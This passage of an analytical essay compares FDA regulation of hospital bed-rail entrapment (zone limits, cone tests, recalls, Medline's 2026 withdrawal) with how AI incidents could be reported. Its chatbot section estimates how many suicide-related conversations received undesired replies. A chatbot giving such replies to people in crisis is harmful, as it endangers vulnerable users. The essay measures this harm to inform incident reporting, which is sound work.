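Mengesha and colleagues rightly argue that comparing two periods is safer than relying on either total, because a steady bias cancels out. But this bias often changes just when a hazard becomes known. Reports of bed entrapments, for example, nearly tripled after the FDA's 1995 alert. The first chatbot lawsuits may also have prompted more reports from families, journalists and lawyers.

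The researchers applied their method to US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that about 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 included an undesired reply, compared with about 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The share with an undesired reply fell from 60 to 33 per cent, while the number rose by about two thirds. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 58.6 per cent probability that the trend was mitigating, 9.8 per cent that both use and harm per use were growing, and 31.6 per cent that the data were inconclusive.

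Even that modest confidence may be too high. The researchers applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent to both years and to every chatbot, so their tripling in exposure reflects only the growth in users. If more people in crisis had begun turning to chatbots, the method would have missed it. They also applied the results of OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones, which probably makes the totals too high. Most importantly, the estimate counts undesired replies rather than injuries, because it uses the data companies have about conversations, which does not show what happened to the people afterwards.

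Mengesha and colleagues' method tracks harms that somebody has already described, and they also say it will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm. The FDA recognised the danger of bed rails by reading individual accounts, and an AI regulator would need sufficiently detailed accounts to do the same.

### What a useful report would contain

The existing forms for AI incidents collect different information. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form mainly covers the product's identity, including a database number, a serial or batch number and the software version. Dixon and Frase's proposed form collects more technical documents, while the OECD's covers how the system was being used and how much it could do on its own. If the housing office reported its bad summary on the Commission's form, an investigator would know which product was involved but might never learn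 about the hundred-word limit.

The Commission's form also concentrates on harm to users, but the tenant never used the software, and neither the Philadelphia police nor Services Australia was using the model that caused them trouble. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that counts users and non-users separately and lets the reporter mark a date or number as known, estimated or unknown.

The table below combines fields from that template, fields from the same researchers' advice on monitoring, and a few based on the bed cases. The system prompt is the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before any user types anything.

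| Field | Counterpart for a bed | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the event and its detection | When staff last saw the patient safe, and when they found them | When the model wrote the summary, and when someone noticed the omission |
| Model name and version | Make and model of the frame | The version that wrote the summary |
| System prompt and settings | Position of the rails and the head of the bed | The hundred-word limit |
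| Tools and connected systems | Mattress and accessories from other makers | Whether the model could open the whole file |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | Photographs and measurements taken before anyone moves the bed | The tenant's letter and the summary |
| Safeguards and recent changes | Repairs and replacement parts | Any update that changed how the model shortens text |
| What people did | Night rounds and response to alarms | The caseworker read only the summary |
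| Outcome, including for non-users | Death, injury or rescue | Loss of the flat |
| Exposure | Number of frail patients behind similar rails | Number of summaries written with the same settings |

The length of the conversation would be worth adding to reports about chatbots. If models do behave worse over thousands of messages, the length could be as informative as the place where a patient was caught. But a reviewer could discover that pattern only if every report gave the length, even when the person filing thought the length was irrelevant.

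No single organisation could complete such a report. In the tenant's case, the housing office knows the system prompt and what the caseworker did. The developer knows which version was running and what had changed, and the tenant may be the only one who knows the outcome. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body give each incident a number so that later reports can be linked to the first. If the developer, the deployer and the person harmed could all use that number, their accounts could be combined.

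The template also asks reporters to describe what the system did before suggesting why. This is sensible because early explanations are often wrong, and a reviewer who has only the explanation cannot correct it. For example, a nurse's note that a patient "fell" is less useful than a note that the patient's chest was between the upper rail and the mattress.

The hardest choice is how to handle conversation logs. Conversations about suicide are among the most private records a company can hold, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data. They recommend collecting as little sensitive data as possible, but acknowledge that this can leave investigators without enough detail to trace what happened. A report could include a short account of the conversation while the developer keeps the full transcript under an order not to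 delete it. That works only if the transcript still exists when someone discovers the conversation, which may be months after the death if a parent can't unlock the phone sooner.

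## How the reports were turned into limits on the gaps in a bed

When the FDA warned hospitals about side rails in August 1995, engineers had no agreed measurements for designing safer ones. "Currently, no universal standards exist," the FDA (1995) wrote. The agency published recommended limits in March 2006, after a committee had done most of the work.

### The workgroup

The committee first met in Washington in April 1999. The Hospital Bed Working Group's *Summary of the Hospital Beds and the Vulnerable Patient Meeting* (2000) describes the committee's second meeting, in Florida in February 2000. By then members had split into subgroups on topics including how to design new beds, what to do about old ones, and when nurses should use rails. The design subgroup limited its work to the places where the parts of a bed system meet, and to entrapments that could kill. It left out falls and restraints.

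Lance Lockwood, who presented the design subgroup's work, came from the bed manufacturer Hill-Rom. More than a dozen of the 34 organisations that had joined by 2004 made beds, mattresses or related equipment. The work would have been hard to do without manufacturers, because they knew the dimensions of their products and the FDA's reports rarely contained those dimensions. Manufacturers also had an interest in limits that their existing beds could meet.

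Leaving out falls made the task manageable, but it meant that limits on gaps could make rails safer without settling whether a bed should have full rails at all. At the same meeting, Richard Neufeld, a doctor at New York's Jewish Home and Hospital, presented a comparison between an ordinary bed and one with smaller rails designed for nursing homes. Residents in the bed with smaller rails had significantly more bed-related incidents, but only a third as many serious injuries that needed medical attention.

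The workgroup needed its members' agreement, which took time. At a meeting in March 2001, someone pointed out that every meeting seemed to generate more projects, according to the minutes, the Hospital Bed Safety Workgroup's *Hospital Beds and the Vulnerable Patient* (2001). Each document had to go through three reviews by the group's legal team and a sign-off by the member organisations. Meanwhile, Michigan had written its own interim guidelines on bed rails, and other states were preparing theirs. Members worried that if they did not hurry, every state would have different recommendations.

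Their timeline called for the FDA to issue its final guidance by the end of 2002. The agency published a draft on 30 August 2004 and the final version on 10 March 2006, more than three years late.

### From reports to body measurements

In 2000 the workgroup reviewed the 390 entrapment reports that the FDA had received between January 1985 and March 2000, looking for where on the bed each patient was caught and which part of the body was involved. The FDA's 2004 draft, *Hospital Bed System Dimensional Guidance to Reduce Entrapment*, lists the resulting seven zones where a patient could be trapped and three parts of the body where entrapment could kill: the head, neck and chest.

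Few of the reports gave the size of the gap, so the workgroup and the FDA used published tables of human body sizes from many parts of the world to set the limits.

A head cannot go through an opening narrower than its width from ear to ear, so a safe opening has to be narrower than the narrowest head at risk. The FDA chose 120 mm (4¾ inches) as its limit. In all the populations it considered, at least 95 per cent of women have heads at least that wide, and in most of those populations 99 per cent do. But among people of small stature, the narrowest 1 per cent of women's heads may measure as little as 95 mm, which is narrow enough to go through a gap just under the limit.

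Necks are harder to measure against, because they give. The neck of a small woman, at the first percentile, is 79 mm across. One published estimate, from a standard for baby gates, is that a neck can compress by 25 per cent. The draft prints no calculation, but these two figures lead almost exactly to its limit of 60 mm (about 2⅜ inches):

79 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 59 mm.

The FDA also took into account that necks lose muscle with age and are not perfectly round. The international standard for electric hospital beds already used 60 mm.

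A V-shaped opening is dangerous for another reason. A neck that slides down into a narrow V is squeezed from both sides by the weight above it, and the narrower the V, the harder the squeeze. For a smooth cylinder of weight W resting in an upright V whose sides meet at an angle θ, each side presses on the cylinder with a force of

N = W ÷ (2 × sin(θ/2)).

This force equals the weight at 60 degrees and is nearly twice the weight at 30 degrees. The horizontal part of the force alone equals the weight at 53 degrees. The draft lists 60 and 53 degrees as critical values in safety standards for other products but doesn't show how they were derived. This simple model reproduces both.

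Accidents with other products suggested that neither angle was strict enough. When the CPSC studied children caught in expandable baby gates, it found entrapments in openings with angles from 33 to 77 degrees and concluded that anything below about 75 was a risk. The FDA instead followed the workgroup, which had taken 60 degrees from a European standard for swimming pool equipment. The FDA pointed out that the patients at risk in hospital beds were adults. That may be a good reason, but the accident data in the draft include no angles to confirm it.

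The final guidance set limits for four of the seven zones.

| Zone | Location | Limit | Part of the body it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any opening within the rail | Under 120 mm | Head |
| 2 | Under the rail, between its supports | Under 120 mm | Head |
| 3 | Between the rail and the side of the mattress | Under 120 mm | Head |
| 4 | Under the end of the rail | Under 60 mm, with an angle above 60 degrees | Neck |

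Zones 2 and 3 have the larger limit because the workgroup believed the head enters these gaps first, so a gap too small for the head would also protect the neck. At the end of the rail, a neck can slide in without the head passing through because the gap is open on one side.

### Testing a bed with a metal head

A tape measure is a poor way to check these limits because a mattress sinks under a patient's weight. The FDA's draft contained no test, but after receiving more than 110 comments, the agency added the workgroup's test methods and a tool for carrying them out.

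The tool is the cone and cylinder that Gentles later left at the edge of an air mattress. Braun interviewed Mark Bruley, an accident investigator at the research agency ECRI who helped develop the tool. The cone is 120 mm across at its wide end and weighs 12 pounds (5.4 kg), like an adult head. The cylinder is 60 mm across and weighs 3 pounds (1.4 kg), like a neck.

The patient must be out of the bed during the test. The tester lays the bed flat, raises the rails fully and pushes the mattress as far as it will go from the rail, because a patient could push it there. In zones 1 and 2, the tester puts the cone into the opening and pulls on it with a force of 12 pounds, measured with a spring scale. If the wide end can get through, a small head could too. Zone 3 also needs only the cone. For zone 4, the tester joins the cone and cylinder and uses the cylinder to check whether the gap is narrow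 enough or steep enough to trap a neck. Health-care staff tried the method in three rounds of trials before the FDA adopted it, and the FDA estimated that it would take about 15 minutes a bed.

The tool presses on the mattress, so it detects gaps that a ruler would miss, but it weighs far less than a patient. The workgroup's 2001 timeline included a 170-pound (77 kg) "shoulder equivalent", presumably to press on the mattress as a patient's body would. When describing the finished tests, Bruley mentions only the cone, the cylinder and the scale. A bed can therefore pass while empty and still open a wider gap when somebody leans on the edge of the mattress.

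Raising the head or foot of the bed also changes every gap except those within the rail. The man whose death a ceiling camera recorded slid off his mattress because the head of his bed was raised. The FDA knew that patients seldom lie on a completely flat bed, and its draft asked for accounts of entrapments in raised positions. But it kept the flat bed as the general basis for its limits because each raised position would have needed its own measurements. Bruley said the agency planned to gather data and consider other approaches.

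The draft applied only the zone 1 limit to beds with powered air mattress replacements, on the grounds that the mattresses' benefit to patients with damaged skin should outweigh the risk of entrapment. It acknowledged that patients had died between such mattresses and the rails, and asked whether to reconsider the exemption. The final guidance still exempted certain pressure-relieving mattresses. People who need these mattresses are often too weak to turn over by themselves, so the exemption affected some of the patients most likely to be trapped.

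### Checking the limits against past accidents

Members of the workgroup then checked whether the proposed limits would have made a difference in the accidents already on file. Where a report gave the model of the bed, they asked its maker for the size of the gap where the patient was thought to have been caught. Four manufacturers supplied dimensions for 215 of the 390 events (55 per cent). If the gap was outside the proposed limit, the workgroup took this as evidence that the limit was appropriate.

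The table includes two zones for which the FDA was only considering a limit.

| Zone | Gaps in the models involved | Proposed limit | What the FDA concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 to 190 mm | Under 120 mm | The limit might have prevented nearly all the events |
| 2 | 76 to 191 mm | Under 120 mm | It would have prevented only about half |
| 3 | 38 to 127 mm | Under 120 mm | Many might still have happened |
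| 4 | 102 to 152 mm | Under 60 mm | It should reduce neck entrapments |
| 5, between split rails | 76 to 559 mm | Under 60 mm or over 318 mm | It might have prevented 20 of 24 |
| 6, between the rail and the headboard or footboard | 22 to 318 mm | Under 60 mm or, at the foot end, over 318 mm | It might have prevented nearly all |

The result for zone 1 is convincing, even though the draft gives the range in the table in its text and 111 to 191 mm in its summary. The wider range would explain why the FDA wrote "nearly all" and not "all". With either range, most of these rails had openings much wider than a small head, and a smaller opening would have kept the head out.

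The smaller gaps in zones 2 and 3 are puzzling because no adult head in the FDA's tables would fit through 76 mm, let alone 38 mm, yet patients had been trapped in beds of these models. One explanation is that the gap was larger when the patient was trapped than when the maker measured it. The makers had measured flat beds fitted with the mattresses they recommended, and the FDA said the results might be "best case measurements". A hospital might have been using a narrower mattress, or an old one that had gone soft.

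The other explanation is that the patient was caught somewhere else. The reports were often too vague for reviewers to tell zones 2, 3 and 4 apart. The zone 2 limit might be adequate if half the accidents assigned to that zone really happened at the end of the rail, but it was probably too loose if they happened where the reviewers had put them. The reviewers could not tell from the data which was true. The vague descriptions did more harm here than in 1995 because the FDA could issue a warning knowing only that rails were trapping people, but to set a limit it needed to know which gap had trapped them.

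As early as February 2000, the workgroup suggested two ways to get better information: one person at the FDA should telephone the source of each report, and the agency should ask for a photograph of the bed with measurements. The final guidance instead asked reporters to supply the missing details themselves.

In the draft, the FDA asked whether it should halve the limits for zones 2 and 3 to 60 mm, noting that mattresses wear and that a restless patient can press one down enough to widen the gap beyond the limit. The final guidance kept the limits at 120 mm. The new test partly addressed the concern about soft mattresses, since the tester pulls the cone against the mattress in zone 2, but it did not account for a heavier load.

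One death already on record suggests that the stricter figure deserved more weight. The woman in Miles and Parker's 1998 letter died in a gap that measured about 100 mm at its widest. Her bed was within the zone 3 limit, although it might have failed the cone test if the cone had pushed down the edge of the mattress. In 2006, according to KUNC, Miles gave families stricter advice than the FDA's. He told them the gap was too big if they could push the mattress over and fit four fingers, or roughly 75 mm, between it and the rail.

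The difference between zone 1 and zone 3 also matters for AI. The FDA based the limit on openings within a rail on human body measurements, so it could set the limit without knowing how many people had died there. A regulator could also, for example, set a maximum for the share of undesired replies a chatbot gives in test conversations about suicide. But it couldn't use body measurements to decide what share is low enough, and test conversations may be no closer to real ones than an empty bed is to an occupied one.

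### The zones without a limit

Zone 5 is the space between two half-length rails on the same side of a bed, where the four Canadian patients described in the 1995 warning were caught. A patient can slide through it feet first, so a limit has to account for the chest as well as the neck. The gap should be either too narrow for a neck or wide enough for a large person to slip through. The FDA used 318 mm (12½ inches) for the wide gap, the chest depth of a man at the 95th percentile. It used men's measurements because their chests compress less than women's and shrink less with age.

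Zone 6 is between the end of the rail and the edge of the headboard or footboard. Zone 7 is between the headboard or footboard and the end of the mattress, and the reports contained no clear case of anyone being caught there.

Kessler gave Braun two reasons why the final guidance set no limits for these three zones. The details of how people became trapped in them were not definitive, and it would be "imprudent" to make sweeping recommendations on such data. The workgroup had also been unable to agree.

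A lack of data is a good explanation for why zone 7 got no limit, but a weak one for zone 5. The proposed zone 5 limit might have prevented 20 of 24 accidents there, or 83 per cent, compared with about half in zone 2, which did get a limit. The draft also noted that split rails were the most common type in many facilities and that reports of entrapment between them were still arriving. Lack of agreement is therefore the more persuasive explanation for zone 5. A limit would have ruled out any gap between 60 and 318 mm on a very common type of bed, which would have been expensive for manufacturers and hospitals. The published records do not show whether cost prevented agreement.

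For patients or beds of particular concern, the FDA suggested using the workgroup's advice on modifying beds. It had also noted in the draft that staff could eliminate entrapment between split rails by lowering the rail at the foot, though they did not always do so.

### Why the limits were only guidance

The notice announcing the final document allowed manufacturers to take another approach if it satisfied the law. Kessler traced the decision not to make the limits binding to the first meeting. He said that after hearing from manufacturers, patient advocates, health-care providers and accident investigators, the FDA concluded that "a single regulatory solution" could not deal with so many sides of the problem.

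That argument is reasonable for much of the bed. A rule for manufacturers would not stop a nursing home from buying a narrower mattress five years later, and it would not cover a nurse's decision about which patients should have rails. But the argument does not work for zone 1, where one company decides the size of every opening, the mattress is irrelevant and the evidence was strongest. The United States already had a binding federal standard for entrapment hazards in bunk beds, so numerical limits on gaps were not new in law.

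The FDA also had few opportunities to enforce a limit before a bed went on sale. Most types of hospital bed, including the ordinary electric kind, were exempt from premarket notification, in which a company shows the agency that a new device is as safe and effective as an existing one. Makers of electric beds did have to follow the FDA's rules on managing the design process, and the draft recommended that they consider the limits when doing so. But Joan Ferlo Todd said in the FDA's 2009 consumer article that the agency "does not regulate the design of the beds".

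The FDA was also reluctant to upset the industry. Before the guidance appeared, the trade magazine McKnight's asked whether beds would have to look drastically different. An FDA official named Pijar did not think so, and said, "The intention is anything but to disrupt the entire hospital bed community." Kessler told Braun that the agency had worked with providers and industry on a gradual process that would not cause "an instant economic upheaval".

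Guidance can still have some force. Some state health departments wrote the limits into their own rules. Elsewhere, inspectors might treat the guidance as the best available practice and cite a nursing home for an unsafe bed. New York already had stricter limits for beds used by people with developmental disabilities. Kessler expected hospitals to adopt the FDA's figures as an everyday standard, and hospitals could insist that new beds meet them. A manufacturer's obligations therefore depended on its customers and their location.

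Miles thought that this was too little, too late. He told KUNC that even with the new guidelines, patients could not rely on hospitals and nursing homes to find dangerous beds, and that the position was "patient and family beware". The guidance came three years and two months later than planned, and the delay alone had lasting effects. If beds last 15 to 20 years and hospitals replace them at a steady rate, they bought between 16 and 21 per cent of their beds in that time, or roughly 400,000 to 530,000 out of 2.5 million. Many of these may have met the limits anyway, but their manufacturers had no final FDA figures to design to.

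Warning labels would have been a quicker measure, since they required no redesign of the bed. In February 2000 one subgroup asked the FDA to consider requiring new labels on devices that facilities clearly used as restraints. In March 2001 the workgroup's timeline still listed labels among its "open issues", with separate warnings for new and old beds and possibly colour coding, along with a list of items to remove from the market. The design subgroup's first "big question" had earlier been whether its recommendations would make people see the beds already in use as "unsafe". A warning label would have had that effect, although the minutes do not record this as a reason for leaving the matter open. In 2006 Miles said that companies were still renting out beds for home use without any label about the gaps.

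The question of warnings came up again in 2012, when the New York Times investigated bed rail deaths. Smithsonian magazine's *Voluntary Guidelines Aren’t Enough To Prevent Deaths From Bed Rails* quotes the newspaper's finding that experts wanted more warnings, but that it was unclear whether the FDA or the CPSC was responsible for some rails. At least 150 adults had died after being trapped in rails between 2003 and May 2012. The magazine judged that the two agencies had known of the deaths for more than a decade and had done little to crack down on manufacturers.

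That November Edward Markey, a member of Congress, wrote to both agencies and the Federal Trade Commission to ask for a national task force on the gaps between their powers. McKnight's reported his letter and the investigation's finding that 61 per cent of the deaths had happened at home. The guidance was least useful there. The FDA and the workgroup recommended assessing home beds too, but their documents made nobody responsible for doing it.

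Other bodies later went further than the FDA on some points. The draft Canadian guidance of 2007 added recommendations on the reliability of rail latches, which had failed in neck deaths that Parker and Miles studied. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, was revising its bed standard while the FDA worked on the guidance, and proposed limits for the equivalents of zones 1 to 6. It published the new standard, IEC 60601-2-52, in 2009. A voluntary American standard for portable rails came out in 2017, before the CPSC made its own rule for them. The FDA still relies on guidance for the rails on hospital beds.

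## Repair and recall of beds already in use

When the FDA published its limits in 2006, American hospitals and nursing homes already owned roughly 2.5 million beds. A hospital bed lasts 15 to 20 years. If facilities replaced their beds at a steady rate, between a third and a half of those in use in 2016, or about 830,000 to 1.25 million, would have been older than the guidance. These older beds, known as legacy beds, needed to be made safer while in use. Recall law was of limited help because it deals with faulty products, and many dangerous beds consisted of sound parts that fitted together badly.

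### How a device recall works

Under US device law, a company makes a correction when it repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects a device where it is used, and a removal when it takes the device away. Part 806 of the device regulations requires a maker or importer to report either one to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, if the aim is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a breach of the law that may create one. For other corrections and removals, the company only has to keep a record of what it did and why it did not report it.

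The company almost always starts the process. The FDA then decides whether the action counts as a recall and puts it in one of three classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to cause harm.

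FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medline, Martha Stewart* (2024) records a typical case. On 5 March 2024 Medline, a medical supply company in Illinois, wrote to customers who had bought any of 2,895 portable bed rails that did not meet a federal standard. It asked them to destroy the rails and asked distributors to notify their own customers. The FDA posted the recall as Class II a month later, so Medline had written to customers before the FDA published its rating of how serious the problem was. The recall could reach every buyer only if each company in the chain knew who had bought the rails from it.

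If a company refuses to act, the FDA can order it under Part 810 to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it. The FDA must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. The company may ask for a hearing, after which the FDA can amend the order to require a recall. The agency rarely uses this power.

The FDA can order a company to notify individuals who have a device, but it cannot order the company to recall the device from them. A compulsory recall therefore would not cover a bed that a family had bought for a frail parent. The FDA also cannot order a recall from a hospital or nursing home if removing the device would put patients at greater risk than leaving it in place.

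### Measuring and refitting legacy beds

A recall starts when a company accepts that its product needs attention. If a nursing home puts a narrow mattress on a sound frame, neither the mattress maker nor the frame maker has much reason to start one. The 2006 guidance therefore relied on facilities to measure their beds and on makers to help them close any dangerous gaps.

Measuring the beds was fairly quick. The FDA estimated 15 minutes a bed, which comes to about 50 hours for a hospital with 200 beds and about 625,000 hours for the whole country, or a year's work for some 300 people. But the job was never finished, because a facility that measured all its beds in 2007 and bought cheaper mattresses in 2009 had to measure them again.

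Repairs were often simple. Staff could fill a gap with foam, fasten a mattress so that it could not slide, fit different rails, or buy a mattress with raised foam edges, which the FDA's bed safety brochure suggests. But each repair could cause a new problem. For example, a thicker mattress may close the gap beside the rail but leave less of the rail above the mattress, making it easier for a restless patient to roll over the top.

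The FDA also announced that it did not intend to enforce the duty of bed makers to report corrections they made in response to the guidance. Otherwise, a company that sent customers foam fillers for an old model would have had to file a report, and the FDA might have classed the action as a recall. Companies that feared publicity or lawsuits could easily have decided to send nothing.

The FDA gave up its best source of information on how many beds makers had repaired. Facilities did not have to send in their measurements either. Nobody could later calculate what share of the dangerous beds had been repaired, so the only national evidence on whether the programme worked came from the same incomplete reports of deaths and injuries that had prompted it.

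### Whether the beds became safer

The FDA received 85 reports of entrapment in 2005, including 35 deaths, and 16 in 2012, including five deaths. Reports fell by 81 per cent and reported deaths by 86 per cent, which looks like a great success.

The fall in reports could also come partly from a fall in reporting. Suppose staff reported 20 per cent of entrapments in 2005 and 10 per cent in 2012. The true numbers would then be

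85 ÷ 0.20 = 425 entrapments in 2005, and

16 ÷ 0.10 = 160 entrapments in 2012,

a drop of 62 per cent. For reporting to explain the whole change, the share that staff reported would have had to fall from 20 per cent to less than 4 per cent. That is hard to believe, since the legal duty to report deaths and serious injuries stayed the same throughout. Some of the improvement was probably real, but these two years alone cannot show how much.

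They are also a flattering pair of years to compare. The FDA's running totals make it possible to fill in the years around them.

| Period | Reports per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 1995 to December 2005 | 56 | 33 |
| 2005 alone | 85 | 35 |
| 2006 to 2008 | 37 | 22 |
| 2009 to 2011 | 27 | 15 |
| 2012 | 16 | 5 |

Deaths in 2005 were close to the average for the previous ten years, but reports were about 50 per cent above it. The FDA had published its draft limits in August 2004, and the attention may have led staff to report more nonfatal cases. Deaths in 2012 were only a third of those in a typical year from 2009 to 2011, but the numbers are so small that one low year could be due to chance. Comparing the decade before 2006 with 2009 to 2012 gives a fall of 56 per cent in reports and 61 per cent in deaths. These are better estimates of the change than a comparison of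 2005 with 2012, though they still depend on staff having reported the same share of events in both periods.

The cases without a death give a reason to doubt that assumption. They fell by 70 per cent, from 50 in 2005 to about 15 a year from 2006 to 2008, while deaths fell by only 36 per cent. A narrower gap ought to reduce near misses and deaths by roughly similar proportions, so staff had probably become less likely to report the milder events. Deaths are a better measure of what happened on the wards because they are harder to overlook.

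Deaths also fell too quickly for new beds alone to explain it. In three years, hospitals would have replaced only 15 to 20 per cent of their stock. The rest of the fall must have come from repairs, less use of rails, missing reports or some mixture of these. Hospitals were already cutting back on rails in 2006, which would reduce deaths even if no one measured the beds. Some of the danger may also have moved with hospitals' older beds to home care and hospices, where the FDA was unlikely to hear of accidents.

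The FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (*TPLC*) database, which groups reports by type of device, has 10,288 reports on powered hospital beds from 2021 to early 2026. Thirty-nine carry the code for physical entrapment, about seven or eight a year, and six carry the code for strangulation. A report can have more than one code. Most of the other reports concern problems such as torn material, unintended movement and silent alarms.

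The drop from 16 in 2012 to seven or eight a year may partly reflect a change in how entrapments were counted. FDA staff made the older count by reading the reports and picking out entrapments in all types of hospital bed. The newer count covers only one category of bed and depends on the codes someone chose for each report. Another 441 reports in that category lack enough information to show what happened to the patient. Reports about these beds doubled from 1,377 in 2021 to 2,791 in 2025, so companies and facilities are still reporting bed problems in general. The figures are consistent with entrapment in hospitals being rarer now than in 2005, but they don't give a reliable rate.

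They are much less informative about homes. The FDA's corresponding *TPLC* page for powered beds designed for home use lists only 86 reports over the same period, four of them coded as entrapment.

### A binding rule for portable rails

The CPSC regulates portable bed rails sold as household goods, and these were handled differently from the rails on hospital beds. In 2013 campaigners petitioned the agency to ban the portable rails or set a mandatory standard. The commissioners deferred a decision in 2014 while a standards committee worked on a voluntary one.

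Consumer product law favours this sort of delay because the CPSC has to rely on a voluntary standard that would reduce the risk enough and that most makers are likely to follow. The committee published its standard in 2017, with limits on gaps, requirements for attaching the rail to the bed, and warning labels. Makers did not follow it, which gave the CPSC the legal basis for a compulsory rule.

The rule took effect in August 2023 and made the voluntary standard binding, with some changes. By then the CPSC knew of 284 deaths. Its staff had counted 174 in a 2014 review for the commissioners, so the agency learned of at least 110 more while it waited for the voluntary approach to work. A rule in 2014 would not have prevented all of these, because some people would have died in rails they already owned. But the additional deaths are a strong argument against waiting nine years to see whether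 companies will follow voluntary limits.

The recalls that followed show that a new rule does little about products people already own. The 2,895 Medline rails in the FDA's 2024 record, which Medline recalled in March, violated the rule because the company had made them after it took effect. In May 2024, Medline and the CPSC recalled another 1.5 million bed assist bars, about 500 times as many. Medline had sold these since 2009 through outlets that included Amazon and Walmart.com.

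Fortune (2024) reported that two people had died in the older rails, one in a nursing facility in Iowa in 2019 and the other, an 87-year-old woman, in a residential care facility in South Carolina in 2023. Medline said it understood that in both cases "the bed rails were not securely attached to the bed". Even if that is true, the design may still have been unsafe, because a tired relative or a busy care worker can easily leave off the retention strap that holds the rails in place, or fasten it loosely. The binding standard has requirements for the strap because secure attachment is part of what makes a rail safe.

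Vive Health, another seller of medical supplies, recalled its rails in the same order. CPSC's *Vive Health Recalls Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2026) describes a February 2026 recall of about 12,355 rails that violated the standard, including one model bought after 21 August 2023. A later CPSC notice covers about 122,000 more rails, including the same model bought on or before that date. Two men, aged 97 and 93, had died in September 2024, at least 17 months before the larger recall, one in an assisted living facility in Texas and one at home in Florida. A customer who bought the model in July 2023 had to wait longer for a refund than one who bought it that September, although the date of purchase does not affect how dangerous a gap is.

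Online sellers have added to the work of recalling rails. The CPSC's *Adult Portable Bed Rails Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) covers about 2,200 rails sold on Amazon under the name Loyoda. Their gaps could trap a person, the retention strap did not meet the standard, the push pins and their holes were the wrong size, and the required warnings were missing. An April 2026 CPSC notice covers about 2,200 rails with similar faults from an online importer called Hepo. These recalls came more than two and a half years after the rule took effect. A compulsory limit gives the CPSC a clear reason to act against such rails, but someone still has to find them among all the products on sale, and small brands can appear faster than inspectors can test their rails.

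The usual remedy in these recalls is a refund. The owner has to make some effort to claim it, and a person who relied on the rail is left with nothing to hold unless the family buys another. People who received a rail second-hand, or found it already on the bed in a care home, may never hear of the recall.

Reports of harm again rose with publicity. The FDA's *TPLC* page for portable rails that count as medical devices lists 29 reports from 2023 to early 2026. Of these, 21 date from 2024, the year of the Medline recalls, and three from 2025. Ten of the 29 are coded as physical entrapment.

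### Medline leaves the market

Medline's hospital beds, a separate product from its portable rails, were the subject of a much larger recall in October 2026. Medline had tried a milder remedy on 26 November 2025, when it wrote to customers about its beds for home care, changing only the instructions and leaving the beds in place. The FDA put this correction in its most serious class.

The letter dealt with two hazards. The hand control, or pendant, could overheat and catch fire, for example if the bed was overloaded or its motor jammed. Medline had received 58 complaints of sparking, burning, melting, smoke or fire, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1013-2026 Class I Ongoing* (2026), a copy of an FDA recall record.

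The second hazard was that the bed could change position and trap a person against another maker's accessory if the person rolled onto the pendant or the accessory pressed on it. The FDA reported that by 18 December one person had died and two had been injured in this way, while the electrical fault had been linked to one death and 12 injuries. The standard test for gaps would not detect the problem because it is done on a flat, motionless bed.

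Medline told customers to hang the pendant on the headboard or footboard, to keep it off the mattress at all times, and to use only Medline's own rails and accessories. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on people at home remembering them every night. A person with dementia who reaches for the pendant in the dark cannot be expected to hang it up again. To follow the advice, families also had to know who made their rails, which may have come from a different supplier years earlier.

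Binson's, a medical equipment supplier, told its customers that Medline had received 18 complaints about other makers' rails or assist bars, a rate of 0.0025 per cent. That implies a denominator of

18 ÷ 0.000025 = 720,000,

presumably the number of beds sold. It is a poor denominator for judging the danger, because most of those beds probably never had another company's rail on them.

Less than 11 months later, on 14 October 2026, Medline announced that it would stop selling all its own-brand beds and recalled the ones in use, along with their rails, mattresses and accessories. The recall included any Medline rails that customers had fitted on the company's earlier advice to replace other companies' rails with its own. According to Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026), Medline also broadened its warning to cover a possible risk of entrapment with any bed accessory, with loose or wobbly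 rails, or if the user lay on the pendant.

It is unclear what prompted the withdrawal. Medline attributed the entrapment warning to its post-market surveillance, and EconoTimes' *Medline Reports Seven Deaths, 35 Injuries Associated With Bed Issues* (2026) notes that the October notice did not establish a single cause for the incidents. The FDA's *TPLC* page for manual beds lists a Class I recall of Medline beds posted on 1 October, two weeks before the announcement. A manual bed has no motor to overheat, so that recall may have concerned entrapment or a mechanical fault. The recall shows that the company's problems were no longer confined to electric beds, but it does not establish that this was why Medline gave up the business.

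The size of the recall is easier to estimate. The November 2025 correction covered 138,412 beds in one FDA record and 35,694 in another, which RegDataLab's *Z-1015-2026 Class I Ongoing* (2026) reproduces. These two of the correction's six records total 174,106 beds, and the October recall must cover more because it includes every Medline model sold in the United States and Canada from 2011 to 2026. If the supplier's percentage is based on beds sold, the total could be 720,000 or higher.

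The number of deaths rose sharply after the announcement.

| Date of count | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | 2 | 14 |
| 20 October 2026 | 2 | 16 |
| 8 November 2026 | 7 | 35 |

The last row comes from FDA's *Medline Updates Customers and Patients on Repair and Replace Program for Recall* (2026), a company announcement that the agency posted. The first row covers only home care beds, and the later rows count serious injuries. Even so, five people are unlikely to have died in these beds in 19 days after ten months with no recorded deaths. It is much more likely that families, suppliers or the company had begun to connect earlier deaths with the beds, as nursing homes did after the FDA's alert in 1995. One of the two deaths in the first count was an entrapment. It is not clear how many of the other five deaths were from entrapment and how many were from fire, so the total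 of seven should not be added to the figures for bed rail deaths.

Medline first recommended taking the products out of use or, in some cases, correcting them before anyone used them again. It changed this advice on 24 October. According to the FDA's *Early Alert*, customers could now keep their beds until Medline repaired or replaced them, as long as they followed new instructions. The change makes sense for someone who cannot get out of bed unaided, because having no bed is worse than having one with a small risk of fire or entrapment. However, the recalled beds will stay in use for some time, probably longest in the homes that are hardest to reach.

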